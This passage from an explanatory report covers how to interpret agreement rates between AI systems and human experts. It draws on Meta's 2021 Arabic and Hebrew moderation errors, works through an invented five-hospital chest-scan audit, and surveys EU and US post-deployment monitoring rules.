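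### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

Restoration rates are especially hard to interpret if the reviewers don't understand the posts. This may have happened during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, when Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing legitimate posts. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to investigate, and its report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, came out in September 2022.

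BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and more often failed to remove content that broke the rules in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the crisis, and the number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days.

The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. BSR gives two reasons: the dialect is less common, and the classifier learned from reviewers who may have misunderstood it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect.

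These two problems can hide each other. Suppose reviewers misread 10% of Palestinian posts, and a classifier trained on their decisions misreads the same 10%. The two will then agree on every post. If Meta later sends the posts to people who know the dialect, agreement will fall to 90%, even though the classifier is no worse and the reviewing has improved. Appeals might expose some of the errors, but only if the people who decide them understand the dialect.

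Meta's rules contributed too. Its ban on praising dangerous organisations drew on American lists of terrorist groups and made no exception for praising such a group's work in government. Since Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break the rule when discussing local politics. Even a classifier that applied the ban perfectly would have removed more Palestinian posts, so retraining the classifier wouldn't have closed the gap.

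BSR could not work out how much each cause contributed. Nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts in the region actually broke the rules, so part of the difference in removals could have come from a difference in how often posts broke them. BSR found unintentional bias but no evidence that Meta had set out to harm any group. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights organisations welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as deliberate.

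Lawfare reports that Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, was still assessing six, and declined one. Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier since the crisis, but was only "assessing the feasibility" of routing Arabic posts better by dialect. The new classifier should help catch Hebrew posts that break the rules, but it doesn't help Palestinians whose posts have been misread by both an AI and a reviewer.

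According to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), Meta has since cut its moderation staff for the EU from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900, as part of a plan to shift the work to AI. Where AI takes over this work, evaluators will have fewer independent human decisions to check it against, and may need to pay local speakers to label a sample.

### One standard or local standards

People disagree about whether a moderation model should apply one standard everywhere or judge posts as each local group would. The best argument for one standard is that local majorities can be unfair to local minorities. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with insults against a religious minority, a model that copies them will leave that minority unprotected. People in different countries also read and reply to the same posts, so a single conversation could fall under several standards. Davani and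 colleagues, whose data could be used to build local models, say that a group shouldn't necessarily have a different policy just because it tends to find more content offensive.

The best argument for local standards is that a supposedly universal standard usually comes from a particular place. Lee and colleagues point out that the posts in most English hate speech datasets come mainly from American users, and GPT-4 agreed with American raters most. On this view, a low agreement rate in Singapore is a warning that the model is imposing foreign judgements, and calling the Singaporean reviewers wrong would hide the problem.

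Separating what a post means from whether it should be allowed resolves part of this dispute. A platform can ban ethnic slurs everywhere and still need local people, or a model with local knowledge, to recognise them. Neither side has much reason to defend a model that doesn't know what "pikey" means. Cases are harder when everyone understands the post but people disagree about whether it is acceptable, as with jokes about religion.

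For those cases, supporters of local standards have to say whose standard counts. The labelling experiments found large differences within countries, which are an obvious choice because they have laws and borders. Moral values don't divide people neatly either. When Davani and colleagues grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, the most cohesive group had a reliability of 0.18, higher than any region's, but the other five ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, no better than the regions.

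Researchers' tests are already based on different answers to this question. Lee and colleagues treat it as a limitation that GPT-4 hardly adapted when they named a country. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) instead tells a model that it is a female or male annotator, and counts the model as biased if its label for the same text changes. A model that adapted perfectly to each group would pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

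To explain a gap between two countries, evaluators can show reviewers in both countries the same posts and ask whether each post breaks the written rule and whether it would offend people where they live. If the reviewers agree about the rule but not about the offence, the gap in live moderation may come from reviewers applying local norms instead of the rule. If they also disagree about the rule, either its wording is unclear or some of them have misunderstood the posts, and a reviewer who knows the dialect can usually tell which.

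## Deciding what to do about a site where agreement is unusually low or high

The following invented audit applies the earlier checks to 1,000 cases from each of five hospitals that use the same AI. The AI reads chest scans for a lung disease and recommends a drug if it finds the disease. The AI's advice matches the doctor's decision if they reach the same diagnosis and, when both find the disease, choose the same drug. An independent test later shows whether each patient had the disease, though few real audits can count on having such a test.

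The AI normally has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and the doctors have 80% and 98%, as in the earlier example on base rates. The agreement formula then predicts the agreement rate for each hospital.

| Hospital | Base rate | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 92% | 92% |
| B | 40% | 84% | 84% |
| C | 30% | 87% | 70% |
| D | 30% | 87% | 71% |
| E | 35% | 85% | 98% |

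With 1,000 cases, chance could move a rate by up to about three points either way, so the rates at Hospitals C, D and E need some other explanation.

### Hospital E: change the workflow

The auditors first check how each hospital records agreement. At E, the advice appears as soon as a doctor opens the scan, while doctors at the other four hospitals enter a decision before the software shows the advice. The auditors ask E's doctors to record a first decision without the advice in 400 cases. The doctors agree with the AI in 340 cases (85%) before seeing the advice and 392 (98%) afterwards. Since 85% is the agreement expected from the base rate, easy patients or an unusually good AI can't explain the 98%.

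The later tests suggest that the doctors switched to the AI's answers because of automation bias, not because they had learned when to trust it. They initially disagreed with the AI in 60 cases and switched to its answer in 54. In two other cases they moved away from it. Of the 54 switches, 28 corrected a mistake and 26 introduced one. Doctors who had learned when to trust the AI would have corrected far more mistakes than they introduced.

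Site E should have its doctors record a decision before they see the AI's advice, and send cases where the decision and the advice differ to a second doctor. About 15% of cases would need this second review, so the change will take up a good deal of doctors' time. Retraining the AI wouldn't help, because it is as accurate at site E as elsewhere.

### Hospitals A and B: leave alone

The observed rates at A and B match the predictions, but the formula holds only if errors are independent, so the match could be a coincidence. The auditors therefore use the later tests to measure accuracy directly. The AI's sensitivity and specificity are about the same at both hospitals, and so are the doctors'. This rules out a worse AI or more sceptical doctors at B. The evidence is weaker at A, where only 50 patients had the disease. The AI found 42 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity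 is 71% to 92%.

Neither hospital needs to do anything about the gap, but the AI may still not be good enough. It misses about 15% of patients with the disease at each hospital, or roughly 8 of every 1,000 patients at A and 60 of every 1,000 at B.

### Hospital D: suspend the advice on one scanner

Site D has 290 disagreements. The auditors sort them by date, doctor and machine, and find that most come from a scanner the hospital has just installed.

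| | Older scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 600 | 400 |
| AI and doctor agreed | 519 (86.5%) | 191 (47.8%) |
| Disagreed, AI right | 39 | 25 |
| Disagreed, doctor right | 42 | 184 |

The same doctors read the scans from both machines, so local custom or a general distrust of AI can't explain the difference. The doctors can't be at fault either, because they were right in 88% of the disagreements on the new scanner. In 180 of the 184 cases where they were right, the AI had raised a false alarm.

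The new scanner might be used on different patients. To check, the auditors reprocess 50 of its scans with the older scanner's settings and run the AI on them again. Agreement rises to 42 of 50, or 84%, so the image settings probably caused the lower agreement.

D should immediately stop showing the AI's advice on scans from the new scanner and tell the supplier, which can correct the image processing or retrain the model. The AI should still run on these scans, with its advice hidden, until its accuracy returns to normal. D has no reason to switch the AI off on the older scanner, where it was right in almost half of the disagreements.

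### Hospital C: change the local settings

C's agreement rate is almost the same as D's, but 165 of its 300 disagreements concern one drug. In each of these, the AI and the doctor both found the disease, but the AI recommended the drug and the doctor prescribed another. The national guideline allows the drug only for patients who can't take the alternative. If the auditors compare only the diagnoses, agreement rises to 86.5%, as expected from the base rate, so the AI isn't misreading C's scans.

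The guideline explains only 153 of the 165 cases, because the other 12 patients could not take the alternative and so were eligible for the drug. A specialist from another hospital should review those 12. For the other 153, the supplier should change C's settings so that the AI follows the guideline, which would raise agreement to 85.3%.

The later tests show who had the disease but not which drug works better. If new trials favour the excluded drug, C's doctors should raise this with the body that writes the guideline. Meanwhile, the AI should not keep recommending a drug they can't normally prescribe.

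### From pattern to action

The table extends the same reasoning to other patterns. The action applies only if the test supports the explanation.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement differs as the base rates predict | Base rates | Measure accuracy on a random sample | Leave alone |
| The gap shrinks among similar cases | Case mix | Check outcomes for the harder cases | Leave alone, or restrict the AI to cases it handles well |
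| One substitution recurs in the same direction | Local law, guideline or insurance | Recount under the local rule and look for exceptions | Change the local settings |
| Disagreements cluster on one machine, form or date | A change in the inputs | Check outcomes and reprocess the inputs | Suspend the advice for those inputs, then recalibrate or retrain |
| Experts say yes more often, whatever the advice | A different threshold | Compare errors at the same rate of saying yes | Agree on a threshold, then adjust the AI or the local practice |
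| One expert accounts for most disagreements | That expert's skill, threshold or habits | Have others judge a sample of the same cases | Train the expert, or learn from them if they are right |
| Agreement rises sharply once experts see the advice | Deference or justified trust | Check outcomes where experts switched | Change the workflow if the switches don't help |
| Disagreements are scattered, and experts also disagree with each other | Uncertain cases | Have several experts judge a shared sample | Leave alone, and report these cases separately |

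A site can show several patterns at once. If D were also in C's country, changing the drug settings would raise D's agreement rate, and managers might think they had solved the problem while the AI went on misreading scans from the new machine.

### What to record for each case

Auditors can run these tests only if the hospital kept the right information. The minimum is:

| Record | What it helps to detect |
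|---|---|
| The AI's advice and any score behind it | Differences in threshold |
| The model's version and the date | Effects of an update |
| The expert's decision before seeing the advice | How far the two agree independently |
| The expert's decision afterwards | How much the advice influences the expert |
| A code for the reader | One unusual expert |
| The type of case, its severity and the machine or form it came from | Case mix and changes in the inputs |
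| The reason for any disagreement | Local rules, and facts the AI lacked |
| The outcome and how the hospital learned it | Which side was right |

Without a record of the machine, D's auditors would have seen only a low average. Hospitals should identify readers by code instead of name, because staff who expect managers to punish them for disagreeing may stop disagreeing. The outcome often arrives months later, so someone has to be responsible for adding it to the record.

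### How reason codes help and mislead

Many systems ask experts to choose a reason from a short list when they reject advice. At C, auditors would find the explanation within minutes if dozens of doctors selected "national guideline" for the same drug.

However, the codes need checking, just as doctors' reasons for departing from Watson's advice did. Suppose C's doctors chose "national guideline" for 190 of the 300 disagreements. A manager who relied on the codes would excuse all 190, but the guideline covers only 153. Twelve of the other 37 involve the patients who were eligible for the drug, and in the remaining 25 the doctor and the AI had disagreed about the diagnosis.

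Busy people also tend to pick whichever reason is quickest. If rejecting advice takes three extra clicks and accepting it takes none, the form encourages people to accept it. One remedy is to ask for a reason in a random tenth of agreements too.

### How many disagreements to review

Where no independent test exists, experts have to review a sample of disagreements. To estimate the share in which the AI is right to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of cases is:

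n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

Here p is the expected share. Using 0.5 is safest because it gives the largest sample. If the site has only N disagreements in total, the sample size falls to n/(1 + (n − 1)/N). The last column is based on three specialists each spending ten minutes on a case.

| Margin | Sample from a very large number of disagreements | Sample from 300 disagreements | Specialist time for the 300 |
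|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 43 | 38 | 19 hours |
| ±10 points | 97 | 73 | 37 hours |
| ±5 points | 385 | 169 | 85 hours |

Comparing two sites takes more work. To estimate the difference between them to within ten points, reviewers need about 193 disagreements from each.

How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If D had no later tests, reviewers could begin with 30 disagreements from the new scanner. If they found the doctors right in 26 of them, the interval for the doctors' share would be 70% to 95%. That is wide, but it would be enough to justify suspending the advice. The reviewers would need many more cases to tell whether a retrained model was slightly better than the old one.

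Reviewers should also check some agreements, because the AI and the local experts may both be wrong. If they find no errors in 100 randomly chosen agreements, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At site B, that would mean about 25 errors among 843 agreements.

### The costs of the two possible mistakes

Because C and D have nearly the same agreement rate, a manager could easily confuse them. If the manager excused D's results as local custom, the AI would keep raising false alarms on almost half of the new machine's scans. D's doctors caught most of these false alarms this time, but a new or exhausted doctor might not, and some patients would then take a drug for a disease they don't have.

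Other hospitals with the same scanner might never hear about the problem. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that mistakes by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice one has no obvious way to share the information widely. A survey by ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, fits this argument. Of 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% said that in the past year they had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey was small, and people with something to report may have been more likely to answer.

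The opposite mistake would be to make C's doctors follow the AI. About 153 of every 1,000 patients would then receive a drug that the national guideline excludes for them. The doctors might also conclude that managers don't want to hear about disagreements, and the hospital would lose its best warning of the next failure.

To avoid excusing a failure, managers should accept "local practice" as an explanation only if a rule or a documented reason covers the particular cases in dispute. Before they press experts to follow the AI, they should have outcomes or a blinded review showing that the AI was right. If neither kind of evidence is available yet, hiding the advice for the disputed type of case usually risks less harm than showing it. On D's new scanner, doctors would avoid 184 wrong warnings or reassurances but lose 25 correct ones.

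### Why a target for agreement is dangerous

Staff can meet a target such as 95% agreement by accepting whatever the AI recommends. Such a target can look like a simple fix to managers who have paid for an AI and may reasonably worry that staff are ignoring it.

Suppose D's managers set that target and its doctors began to defer as often as E's, accepting the AI's answer in 90% of the cases where they had disagreed. The 290 disagreements would fall to 29, and agreement would rise from 71% to 97%, well above the target. The doctors would correct about 58 of their own mistakes but replace about 203 correct decisions with wrong ones, so the hospital would make about 145 more errors per 1,000 patients.

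Experiments suggest that doctors follow bad advice. Venkat (2026), in *Healthcare AI Evaluation Frameworks*, cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when clinicians saw predictions from a biased AI. Venkat, a venture capital investor, recommends tracking how often users accept or override advice and also measuring the results that the AI and its users achieve together.

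An agreement target can also distort the supplier's work. The easiest way to raise agreement is to train the model on each hospital's past decisions, which would teach it the doctors' mistakes too.

A better use of the agreement rate is to decide when to investigate. Each hospital would have an expected range, based on its base rate and case mix, and a result above or below that range would prompt an investigation. E's 98% would then get as much attention as D's 71%. If managers want a target for staff, they could ask them to make a first decision before seeing the advice in most cases, or to reach a certain accuracy on cases with known outcomes. Staff could game these targets too, but not simply by agreeing with the AI.

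### When to repeat the audit

A new version of the AI can change its advice in many cases while barely changing how often it agrees with the doctors. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions on 1,000 stored cases and the advice differs in 60. If the new version newly agrees with the doctors in 31 of those and newly disagrees in 29, the agreement rate rises by only 0.2 points. Reviewers need to read only the 60 changed cases to find out whether the update is an improvement. The hospital should complete this review before it switches versions, and postpone the switch if the new errors cluster in one kind of patient.

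The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, in the US, a manufacturer can update a device without another regulatory submission if the changes are covered by an approved "predetermined change control plan". These plans include performance requirements and may require the manufacturer to notify users.

Tests on stored cases can miss problems. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes periodically revalidating a device from monitoring its output in clinical use, and recommends monitoring for AI whose output is inherently unpredictable. A hospital may need both. At D, the stored cases came from the older scanner, so the AI would have passed a revalidation that used them while failing on the new scanner.

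The audit is worth repeating after a site gets a new machine, records system or guideline, and a few months after any update, when staff have adjusted to it. A full audit every year and a quick check of agreement rates every month seem a reasonable minimum for a system that affects treatment.

### What regulators require after deployment

The EU's AI Act will require much of this monitoring, but not yet. Its rules for high-risk systems distinguish the provider, which supplies the AI, from the deployer, such as a hospital or court that uses it. *Article 26*, on the EU's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to:

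- monitor the system according to its instructions and assign trained people to oversee it
- tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider
- keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months

Six months is too short for many cancer outcomes, though the article also requires the period to suit the system's purpose. The article does not require the hospital to record what the doctor thought before seeing the advice.

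The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks this year's changes to the Act, shows that providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. For medical devices, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights law, because injuries already fall under the EU's device rules.

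The amendments, which took effect in the summer of 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as some AI that assists courts | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* confirms that medical devices belong to the later group. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market by its compliance date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

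The US has no general duty to monitor how well an AI device performs in use, although the FDA can order monitoring for particular devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes a draft guidance from January 2025, which advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". FDA guidance isn't binding even when final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing this one is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them.

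Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. But the AHA, which represents American hospitals, told the FDA that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunction, injury and death. The AHA suggested adding a category for differences between a model's training data and the patients it is used on in practice. At present, D's false alarms might not fit any category if the doctors caught them in time.

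Some advisory AI faces even less scrutiny. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* notes that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently. That makes sense if clinicians do review them, but E's doctors could review the advice and mostly accepted it.

The FDA is also paying for better data. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will build a national system to monitor clinical AI, with public dashboards and at least a year of data from participating hospitals. ECRI will be recruiting those hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards won't be ready soon.
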